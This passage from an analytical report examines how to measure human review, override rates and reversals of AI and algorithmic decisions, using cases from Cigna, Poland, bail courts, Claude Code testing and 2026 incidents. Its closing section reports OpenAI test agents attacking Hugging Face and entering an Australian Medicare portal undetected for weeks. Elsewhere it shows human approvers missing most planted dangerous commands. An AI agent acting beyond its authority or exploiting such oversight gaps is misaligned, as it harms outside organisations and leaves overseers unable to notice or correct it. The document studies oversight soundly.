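Internal documents showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February. At a minute per claim, that would have taken her about 2,017 hours, more than the 1,416 hours in those two months, including nights and weekends. Investigators can do the same arithmetic elsewhere if they know the number of cases and the number of reviewers. It can show that most reviews were not substantive, although it cannot prove that any particular review was.

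Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said the system sped up payment for routine screenings and never prevented care, because the reviews took place after treatment. The company did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated in one document that only 5 percent would. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for his blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. An outside reviewer then read van Terheyden's medical record and found the test justified, seven months after he had taken it.

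Regulators and politicians began asking questions within months. A US House committee requested documents from Cigna, ProPublica reported. The committee's chair noted that about 80 percent of the denials patients appealed under the company's Medicare Advantage plans were overturned. This figure is not an error rate for PxDx, because it covers refusals to authorize treatment in advance, and because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case.

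Patients also sued in 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of the case go ahead but dismissed the claims that Cigna had improperly denied benefits, which the plaintiffs could amend, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Courthouse News reported that he also dismissed three plaintiffs whose insurance claims, Cigna said, had not gone through the algorithm. He did not rule on whether the system was lawful. In August 2026, the two sides were still gathering evidence. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by then, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the court had scheduled a trial for November 30, 2027.

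AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes a scoring system that the Polish government introduced at its job centers in 2014. The system used 24 pieces of information, some from a computer-based interview, to sort each unemployed person into one of three groups. The group determined what help the person could apply for. About 30 percent were in the third group, for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and in practice the job centers offered them little.

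The designers meant the score to be advisory, and the software let clerks accept or refuse it. Early statistics suggest that clerks overrode it in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. Their review mattered all the more because the unemployed had no right to challenge the computer's decision or demand that a person intervene. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska conclude that profiling excluded large numbers of people from employment programs and deprived them of a right of appeal.

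In many areas, the computer's score effectively determined the decision, while in others clerks treated it as one part of a broader assessment. An investigator who visited a single office could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the country as a whole.

Campaigners went to court to get information about the system, the state audit office found it ineffective and said it could lead to discrimination, and 80 percent of job centers wanted changes. In 2018, the Constitutional Court ruled against it on the narrow ground that parliament, not the government, should have specified what data the system used. The government then moved to abolish the scoring by December 2019. According to *Profiling help for an unemployed person*, it ended that June, after profiling had become a routine procedure.

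### Code review in 2025 and 2026

PxDx and the Polish score were simple systems that followed fixed rules. The best recent measurements of people reviewing the work of modern AI come from software development, where companies record who wrote each change and who approved it. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked his engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally check before it is merged.

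*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. Output per developer roughly doubled by the end. The company's total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. By the end, the company labeled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI.

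The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 percent. Human reviews also became less substantive. He et al. call a review substantive if it includes a comment written by a person, and the share of pull requests with such a review fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that a person approved without commenting stayed at about half. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

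The engineers kept reading each other's code even as these percentages changed, and the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. If the percentages and the growth figure start from the same months, then for every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 39 received a human comment and 11 had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and of those 310, about 65 received a comment and 99 had no human review. People were reviewing more code than before, but the number of pull requests with no human review had grown about ninefold.

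Less human review did no visible damage to the code over these months. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, and fixes were not unusually common after AI-written changes. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on AI tools. Comments are also an imperfect measure of substantive review, since an engineer may read a change carefully and find nothing to say. The figures don't account for the stakes of each change, so they cannot show whether people concentrated on the changes that could do the most harm.

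The company's leaders had chosen to watch the number of merged pull requests, which rose as they had hoped, so they would not have seen any of this in that number. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much people review and how deeply, deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without a person, and keeping track of the code that people no longer review.

AI developers have begun to publish their own measures. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that, as of August, its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. "Leads" is level AL4 on Anthropic's scale, at which Claude has the leading role and people supervise. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. An outsider could check it by having people rate a random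 sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings.

The index measures how much of the work has shifted to Claude, so even if the 26 percent is accurate, the other 74 percent is not the share of work that people review. Supervision could mean checking every result or glancing at a weekly summary, and people might also approve work without checking it when Claude only assists. To learn whether Anthropic's staff still examine the work, an investigator would have to sample the supervised projects and look for evidence of the four conditions.

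The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* also suggests that review at Anthropic was still having an effect in mid-2026. It reports that the company said human code review had become the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code. If engineers had been approving everything without checking it, review would not have slowed the work. But a bottleneck also gives a company a reason to review less, and the company that He and colleagues studied responded to one by automating much of the work.

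### What a fall in review can show

Cigna's executives kept their power when the company's doctors signed denials without opening files. In 2014, the executives considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. They estimated that the company would deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and save about $2.4 million. They noted that customers would have a negative experience, and then added the test. They had examined the rule closely, and they got the savings they wanted because nobody below them examined the cases. In Poland, clerks deferred to a score, but the government could still abolish it, and did so under pressure from courts and critics.

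A fall in review by frontline staff fits both elite capture and disempowerment that includes the elite. Leaders who are gaining control may want fewer officials who can question a decision, but frontline review may also fall while leaders are losing control themselves. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so the fall does little to show which outcome is happening. The frontline figure is still useful to citizens, who may want to know whether anyone will read their case.

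Review by the top group is more informative than review by frontline officials. Suppose that in two countries, the weighted share of decisions that frontline officials review falls from 70 to 10 percent. In the first, the president and her ministers still review half of the most consequential decisions. In the second, the leaders' share has fallen from 50 to 5 percent. Joint disempowerment is more plausible in the second country, but not established, because its leaders may have chosen to delegate and still be getting what they want.

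A practical test is whether leaders could resume reviewing decisions. A president could pick twenty decisions at random from those her government no longer examines and order a full review of each before it takes effect. Her staff would need the original records, people who can still do the analysis without the AI system, and enough time to finish. If they complete nineteen, she can still check decisions and is choosing not to, but if they complete only two, she has largely lost that ability. A ruler who understands her position has a strong reason to keep at least a few people who can check the systems' output. If review by the top group has collapsed and nobody can restart it, this points towards joint disempowerment, though it isn't proof, because the same thing could happen under a careless elite with faithful AI.

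Whether people could resume reviewing will rarely have a plain yes or no answer, so the investigator should record what resuming would require. At the company that He and colleagues studied, restoring the old share of pull requests with a human comment would take about 86 percent more commented reviews at the current volume. The company could restore that share by hiring reviewers or slowing down. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PxDx, said that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors. Resuming would be expensive for both companies, but nothing in either case suggests that they couldn't do it. It would be more worrying if the people with the necessary skills had retired and nobody had trained replacements, or if competitors would drive out any company that slowed down.

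One objection to treating a low review share as evidence of joint disempowerment is that every large government in history would qualify, because leaders have never reviewed most decisions made in their name. A president in 1990 did not read benefit claims or building permits, and she approved many larger proposals based on a one-page summary. Superiors who approve proposals because they cannot judge them, like the one Aghion and Tirole describe, were common long before AI.

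The objection is right about the level of review, so investigators need a baseline from before the AI systems arrived, as they do for control. Weighting decisions by their stakes also helps, because a president who ignores a million permits but studies ten national projects may score well. The more important difference is that when the president signed a summary in 1990, a deputy minister had usually read the report behind it and an engineer had checked the figures, and she could call in either of them. If AI systems write the report, check it and summarize it, perhaps no one at any level has examined the decision. Investigators should therefore report the weighted share of decisions that no person reviewed, alongside the shares for each level. That share would have been low for major decisions in most earlier governments, even if their presidents read very little.

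Reviewing a high share of decisions does not prove that people control them either. Brandt's wishes made almost no difference to the river. Brandt could have read the whole plan and rejected it, and the digging could still have gone ahead.

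## Interpreting how often AI recommendations are overridden

A person who has read a file properly still has to refuse the AI system's recommendation when it is wrong. Many organizations log refusals, so an investigator can often calculate the override rate, the share of AI recommendations that a human rejects or changes. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that people have lost control, nor does a high rate necessarily mean that they still have it, because the rate also depends on things that have little to do with control, such as how good the recommendations are.

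### Why people rarely refuse

Suppose officials accept 98 percent of what a ministry's planning system recommends. The advice may serve the minister well, as it would under faithful delegation. Officials would then have little reason to override it, and doing so more often would make decisions worse.

Alternatively, the officials may trust the system too much. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system without noticing or considering information that contradicts it. People make omission errors when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors when they act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research showing that experts are susceptible too, and that the bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check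 the system.

Time pressure can produce the same low override rate in people who trust the system less. An official who handles two hundred files a day may know that some recommendations are wrong but have no time to find out which. Others lack the authority to override them, or fear the consequences, as the Polish job center clerks did.

Even judges, who are free to reject a recommendation, may find it safer to follow it. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the risk predictions stayed the same. Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation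 reduces a judge's liability for mistakes.

Voters can have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards, and the number of defendants who missed court or committed new crimes changed little.

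An investigator can separate some of these causes by changing one condition at a time. If officials refuse more recommendations after she halves their caseload, they were short of time. If they refuse more once they no longer need a supervisor's signature, they lacked authority. If neither change makes a difference, either the advice is good or the officials trust it blindly, and she cannot determine which from the override rate.

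### Why frequent refusals do not prove control

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription might interact badly with another drug or trigger an allergy. Doctors dismiss most of these warnings. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 percent of warnings. Where experts checked the overrides, they judged between 29.4 and 100 percent of them appropriate.

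A doctor who dismisses nine alerts in ten may be separating useful alerts from irrelevant ones, or she may have stopped reading them. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug-interaction alerts at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Staff accepted 40 percent of the alerts. The researchers examined 496 overrides by the 62 people who overrode alerts most often and considered 68.2 percent of those overrides appropriate. Some of the remaining overrides put patients at risk of dangerously low blood pressure or heart damage.

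The logs can also misclassify what the doctor did. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2 percent of 7,098 alerts. But the most common reason they gave, at 33 percent, was that they would monitor the patient as recommended, and another 27.1 percent said they would adjust the dose as recommended. In these cases, the software recorded a refusal even though the doctor said she would act on the warning. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* notes that a doctor may also override an alert and later stop one of the drugs or order a heart test because of it.

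A minister's high override rate could be just as misleading. A planning system might send her many proposals she is sure to reject, along with a few that matter. She could reject 40 percent of the proposals and still approve every harmful project.

### Two offices with the same override rate

Two offices each receive 10,000 recommendations in a year and override 200 of them. They differ in their number of conflict cases, which are recommendations that a well-informed person in charge would refuse.

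| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Conflict cases | 200 | 2,000 |
| Overrides in conflict cases | 150 | 150 |
| Overrides in other cases | 50 | 50 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Override rate within conflict cases | 75% | 7.5% |
| Conflict cases that go through | 50 | 1,850 |

Office A stops most of the recommendations it should stop, while Office B lets 1,850 of them through. The overall rate hides this because it mixes three quantities:

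r = qc + (1 − q)n

Here r is the override rate, q is the share of recommendations that are conflict cases, c is the override rate within conflict cases, and n is the override rate in all other cases. For Office A, q is 0.02 and c is 0.75. For Office B, q is 0.20 and c is 0.075. In both offices qc is 0.015, and the 50 mistaken overrides bring r to 0.02. If Office A's planning system slowly became misaligned and its staff became less careful, the office could end up with the same figures as Office B without its override rate ever changing.

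The better indicator is therefore c. But a reviewer who refused everything would have a c of 100 percent without exercising any judgment, so an investigator should also measure n and subtract it. The result, c − n, equals control as defined earlier, provided that overrides take effect, which requires a separate test. A recommendation goes ahead with probability 1 − n when the responsible person wants it and 1 − c when she wants the opposite, and the difference between these is c − n. It is about 0.74 in Office A and 0.07 in Office B. A doctor who dismissed 92 percent of alerts whether or not they were right would score 0.

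The number of conflict cases also matters. Suppose a third office has only ten conflict cases and catches none of them. Its c is 0, but if the staff refuse nothing else, the person in charge still gets what she wants 99.9 percent of the time. She is well served, at least while the system's aims match hers.

### How to find the conflict cases

Organizations do not log which recommendations were conflict cases, so an investigator has to find or create them. She can plant errors by writing recommendations that clearly go against the minister's aims and mixing them in with the real ones. She records whether the reviewer refuses each one, and cancels any approved ones before they take effect. With 200 planted errors and a true c of 75 percent, her estimate would probably be within six percentage points of the true value. But it may be too high if her errors are easier to spot than real ones, since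 a misaligned system would presumably write a more persuasive case for a project than she would.

The investigator can also pick 500 recommendations at random and ask a qualified colleague to decide each case without seeing what the system recommended or the first reviewer decided. If the colleague's decision differs from the recommendation, the case may be a conflict case, or the colleague may be wrong.

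Even a few mistakes by the colleague can distort the result. Suppose the colleague gets 5 percent of cases wrong. Office A's sample would contain about 10 real conflict cases, and the mistakes would add about 25 false ones, which the first reviewer was right not to override. Office A's measured c would fall from 75 to about 21 percent. Office B's sample would contain about 100 real conflict cases and 20 false ones, so its measured c would fall only from 7.5 to about 6 percent. Office A, the careful office, would therefore lose most of its apparent advantage. To prevent this, a third person should examine every disagreement before the investigator counts it.

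The investigator can also compare recommendations with aims the leader recorded earlier. Before the planning system gives advice about water, the minister might write that no project may cut a town's supply by more than a tenth. The investigator then looks for recommendations that break this rule and checks what happened to them. This method misses conflicts the minister did not foresee. She may also change her mind for good reasons, so she should be free to revise the rule, with a dated explanation.

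### Child-welfare screeners and a software fault

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally created something close to a planted-error test. Screeners there answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide which the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the software labeled the call a mandatory investigation, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

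For a time, the software miscalculated some inputs and displayed wrong scores. Most were close to the correct score, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction, all of which the screeners could choose to investigate or drop.

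The screeners overrode 34 percent of the mandatory labels and sent the rest of the labeled calls for investigation. When the label was a mistake, they overrode it 43 percent of the time. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. More than half of the underestimated calls that they investigated led the county to open a case for the family, compared with 15 percent of the others, which suggests that the screeners had noticed real danger.

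The correct score was only a prediction, so some calls with a mistaken label may have deserved an investigation anyway. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that the screeners had the advantages of hearing the calls, being able to look up the original records, and having learned the job before the score existed. It is unclear whether people who had always worked with the score would do as well. If an AI system wrote the only summary of a case, the first two advantages would disappear immediately, and the third would disappear as experienced staff retired.

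### Judges and risk scores

Bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city are a real counterpart to the two offices. They could legally consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested for a new crime before trial. An algorithm scored that risk and recommended release or detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain, or 18 percent overall.

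To find out whether the overrides helped, the researchers compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released, but the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate this from defendants whom other judges had released.

About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had chosen at random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm. Yet the better and worse judges overrode it at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The better judges seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the others attached more to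 demographic factors such as race. The estimates are too imprecise to identify which judges were good, but they show that an override rate can reveal almost nothing about the quality of the overrides.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied a case in which overriding recommendations may not have been a mistake. Virginia's legislature wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. From 2002, courts across the state received a risk score, and the sentencing guidelines recommended a lighter punishment, such as probation, for offenders below a cutoff. A comparison of offenders just below the cutoff with very similar offenders just above it shows that the recommendation reduced the chance of incarceration by 6 percentage points and shortened sentences by about 23 percent. Judges still gave the lighter punishment to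 fewer than half of those for whom the guidelines recommended it.

The scores did not clearly reduce reoffending, and judges seemed to use them less over time. One reason was that judges went easier on young offenders, whom the algorithm rated as high-risk because of their age. Introducing the score raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders. The increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac again conclude in the 2024 journal version that the pattern suggests judges had other objectives.

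A recommendation can conflict with one person's aims while serving another's. A judge who spares a 19-year-old from prison controls that sentence, but she may be frustrating the legislature. Clerks who refuse to carry out a president's planned evictions would raise the override rate while reducing the president's control. If they stopped refusing, the president's control might increase. An investigator trying to distinguish elite capture from joint disempowerment should therefore identify the recommendations that conflict with the leader's aims separately from those that conflict with the staff's. If she combined them, she could mistake the defeat of disobedient officials for a loss of power by the leader.

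### People supervising AI agents

More recent evidence comes from people who use AI agents, systems that take actions such as running code or sending messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent asked for permission before each action, but users could turn on automatic approval for all actions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions used it in over 40 percent.

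Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from checking every action to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, so an investigator who counted only refused permissions could mistake the change for a loss of oversight. But not all interruptions are conflict cases. About 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures also don't measure how many bad actions users failed to stop. They come from one company, and Claude itself classified the reasons for the interruptions.

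Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported in August that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so careful users might have approved nearly as many. To test whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one prompt with the text of a clearly dangerous command, which would never run.

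Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. They caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Users are more critical of plans, rejecting 39 percent of those that Claude Code presents for approval. The same product can therefore have an override rate of 3 percent or 39 percent, depending on which kind of request an investigator counts.

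These results deserve some caution because Anthropic used them to justify a product change. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and they worked in a test environment where a mistake could not damage their own projects. A programmer protecting her own company's database might be more careful. The study also tested only one kind of conflict, an obviously dangerous command. It is still the most direct recent measurement here of how well people supervise AI agents, and even if the testers had caught considerably more of the dangerous commands, they would still have approved most of them.

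Anthropic's solution was to have an automated classifier check the actions in place of the user. It blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands. In October, the company said it would extend this to most of its Claude apps. If the classifier blocks what the user would want blocked, her control could rise even as the number of actions she refuses herself falls to zero. But she then depends on a second AI system to check the first, and a person who misses most dangerous commands would have trouble noticing if that system failed. Users can switch the feature off, and Anthropic still recommends that they review high-stakes changes themselves.

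### The case against asking for more refusals

Some policymakers have tried to solve the problem by encouraging people to disagree with algorithms more often. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Several suggest that if people agree with an algorithm too often, the government should treat the resulting decisions as fully automated.

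Green argues that this approach has two flaws. People are generally bad at telling which recommendations are wrong, so requiring more overrides will produce more mistaken overrides. The requirement also makes a faulty algorithm look safe. If officials must constantly correct an algorithm, the agency should repair it or stop using it. Otherwise frontline workers take the blame for errors they failed to catch, while the agency leaders who chose the algorithm escape blame. He proposes that agencies publish evidence that their human oversight works and obtain public approval before they use an algorithm.

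The bail study strongly supports Green's concern about the quality of overrides, and the planted-error test with coding agents suggests that the problem persists with modern AI. The best counterexample is Allegheny County, where screeners corrected many errors under good conditions. Virginia's judges complicate the argument because an override that looks like a bad prediction may be a deliberate choice to be merciful. The overall override rate is still a poor target, since an agency could meet it by having staff reject recommendations at random, which would leave c − n at 0.

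### From frontline staff to leaders

Nearly all of this evidence is about judges, screeners, doctors and programmers. To tell elite capture from joint disempowerment, an investigator would need the same measurements for presidents, ministers, chief executives and boards. The investigator cannot assume that these leaders would do as badly as the testers or as well as the screeners. A president has more authority than a clerk and can order as many second opinions as she likes, but she usually sees a summary of a summary and may not learn for years whether a decision was a mistake.

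Surveys of leaders would be weak evidence of how often they override AI recommendations. An executive who says she regularly challenges her AI system's advice may be remembering a few memorable refusals, and she has reason to sound in charge. Figures from companies that sell AI oversight tools may also be biased, because the vendor benefits if customers believe that people review AI recommendations badly without its product or well with it. Both sources are more useful if they come with logs, a clear definition of an override, and a test with known correct answers.

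A willing leader could run a small planted-error test. Each year, her office could add twenty recommendations that violate aims she had recorded beforehand. A trusted official outside the AI systems could keep the list and cancel any she approved. If she refused 15 of the 20, her true refusal rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 51 and 91 percent. If she refused 2, it would probably be between 1 and 32 percent. Twenty cases are too few for a precise figure but enough to distinguish a leader like Office A's from one like Office B's.

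The investigator would also need to know how common real conflict cases are. If they are rare, or the leader catches most of them, she may be gaining control even though she overrides very few recommendations overall. Joint disempowerment becomes more likely if these cases are common and increasing, and neither she nor anyone working for her catches them.

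## Testing whether leaders can reverse what AI systems have done

Even a careful office lets some bad AI recommendations through, and its leader will eventually discover some of them and want them undone. Whether she can get them undone is good evidence of how much control she has, because she now wants something different from what the AI system has produced. A reversal occurs when a leader orders an AI-driven outcome stopped or undone, people or machines carry out the order, and the change lasts.

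### Five steps, and what failure at each one means

To reverse what an AI system has done, a leader has to notice the problem, decide on a reversal, order it, have it carried out and keep it in place. An investigator can time or count each step.

| Step | Measure | What repeated failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Days from the first harmful action until the leader learns of it | Her information is poor, or the AI systems that supply it mislead her |
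| Decide | Days from learning of it until she decides to reverse it | Usually that she would rather not, which fits elite capture |
| Order | Days from the decision until an order reaches someone able to act on it | She lacks the authority, or nobody knows who is responsible |
| Carry out | Share of the order completed, and the cost | Staff, AI systems or dependence on them defeat her, a possible sign of joint disempowerment |
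| Keep in place | Share of reversals that have lapsed a year later | Competitors or the systems themselves bring the outcome back |

A failure in the fourth row still needs an explanation. If officials ignored the order because they disliked it, the leader has lost control to them, which was common long before AI.

A reversal requires all five steps, so its probability is the product of five probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

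P(reversal) = P(notice) × P(decide) × P(order) × P(carry out) × P(keep)

Suppose two prime ministers, Costa and Duarte, each notice 90 percent of the harmful outcomes their AI systems produce, and 95 percent of their decisions to reverse an outcome lead to a proper order. Costa decides to reverse only 10 percent of the outcomes she notices, but her staff carry out 90 percent of her orders, and 90 percent of those changes last. Duarte decides to reverse 90 percent, but her staff carry out only 30 percent of her orders, and 30 percent of those changes last. Each achieves a lasting reversal of about 7 percent of the harmful outcomes.

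If both always decided to act, Costa would reverse about 69 percent and Duarte about 8 percent. Costa is unwilling to reverse what the AI systems have done, whereas Duarte is unable to. An investigator who counted only completed reversals would miss this difference, even though Costa's country fits elite capture and Duarte's may be heading for joint disempowerment.

Leaders who don want to act often claim they can't, so the investigator should look at how the same leader behaves when her own interests are at stake. If a prime minister takes three years to stop a system that harms the poor but three days to stop a similar one that harms her donors, she could have stopped the first one sooner.

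### Two algorithms that governments withdrew

Two public cases from before the current generation of AI, both involving simple rule-based software, show how much of a delay can come from the decision alone.

The British government cancelled England's school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and rank the students in each subject. It then calculated grades with an algorithm that relied largely on the rankings and on each school's past results. When the A-level results came out on August 13, about 39 percent of the grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Students protested, and members of the governing party complained. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, ruled out a change of course on August 15, but two days later he announced that students would get the teachers' grade or the algorithm's, whichever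 was higher.

Students could see their grades, so the problem was obvious without an investigation. The decision to withdraw them took four days, although ministers had earlier warnings. A parliamentary committee had raised concerns about fairness in July, and Scotland had abandoned its own adjusted grades on August 11. The order was easy to carry out because Ofqual had already collected teachers' estimates for every student, which could be used instead. The change lasted, and in 2021 the government relied on teachers' judgments without an algorithm. But the reversal came after universities had filled places using the withdrawn grades, and it raised the share of A-level grades at A or above to about 38 percent, from about 25 percent in 2019.

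Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015 and expanded greatly in 2016. The government took a welfare recipient's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights, and demanded money back if the result did not match what the person had declared. Somebody who had worked for six months and properly claimed benefits for the other six could appear to owe thousands of dollars. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging income did not fit the law. By January 2017, the Australian press was widely reporting complaints about the scheme. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a case in the Federal Court. In May 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million.

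A royal commission found in 2023 that the Cabinet had approved Robodebt on misleading information about whether it needed new legislation. That helps explain why some ministers did not see the problem in 2015, but it cannot explain why the scheme continued for nearly three years after the complaints became national news. The government was able to reverse Robodebt, since the software could not have prevented a shutdown, but for a long time it chose not to. Stopping had disadvantages for the government, which had counted the recovered money as savings. Staff checking cases by hand had also handled only about as many in a year as the scheme did in a week at its peak.

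The two governments differed in speed more because of which citizens were affected than because of how well they controlled their software. The exam grades hit families in every constituency on the same morning, while Robodebt's letters reached people on benefits one household at a time, and many of them had little money or standing to fight back. Days to decision therefore partly measures citizens' leverage. Under elite capture, an investigator should expect more cases like Robodebt, in which leaders know about the harm and could end it but let it continue.

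### Who noticed the incidents of 2026, and when

Noticing what a system has done is harder with AI agents, because their actions may leave no letter or exam result for a victim to complain about. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data had been affected. An internal alert followed on July 19. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day. These dates come from *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

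By that count, OpenAI took nine days from the start of the main attack to trace it to its agents. Hugging Face had already ended the attack, two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The attack was over before OpenAI's leaders knew their agents were responsible, so the incident cannot show whether an order from the leaders would have stopped the agents.

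The count also depends on the start date. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal OpenAI team noticed on about May 26 that models under test had reached the open internet. An independent researcher later found activity against Hugging Face from as early as May 13, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the May 13 event. Counting from May 13, attribution took 68 days. An investigator should report both figures, because a company that chooses its own start date can make detection look faster than it was.

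The first person to notice a problem is rarely the person who can act on it. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. According to a New York Times report excerpted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), two employees had emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time.

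If the report is right, the failure to notice began with a decision by the executives, who could have paid for closer monitoring but preferred to keep the release date. The employees are anonymous, though the newspaper saw their messages. They were worried about monitoring in general, so the executives may not have foreseen anything like the July attack. Even so, the episode shows why an investigator should ask who chose the monitoring budget before treating slow detection as a sign of lost control.

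In the second incident, a government had to wait for a company to tell it what had happened. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare statistics portal on June 18. OpenAI learned of it during a review in August and emailed the responsible agency on September 10, 84 days after the access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had logged the incident by August 12. The company therefore took up to 55 days to notice the access, then at least 29 to tell the agency.

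The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The agency told the country's cyber security center five days later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, Information Age reports. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had acknowledged that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch". OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. But for 84 days, the elected government could not have reversed anything the agent had done, because it didn't know about it. Reversing an AI system's actions starts with knowing about them, so the system's owners can have control that a country's rulers lack.

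These delays also make it unsafe to rely on the incidents that companies find themselves. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, yet it acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them. An investigator could usefully measure the share of known incidents that the company found first. A falling share could mean either that leaders were becoming less aware of what their systems were doing or that outsiders were looking harder, so the investigator would also need to track the outsiders' effort.

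### Did the pauses work?

The pauses of 2026 provide more evidence about the later steps. OpenAI had already withdrawn one system after trouble in internal use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company paused staff access to a long-running model, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

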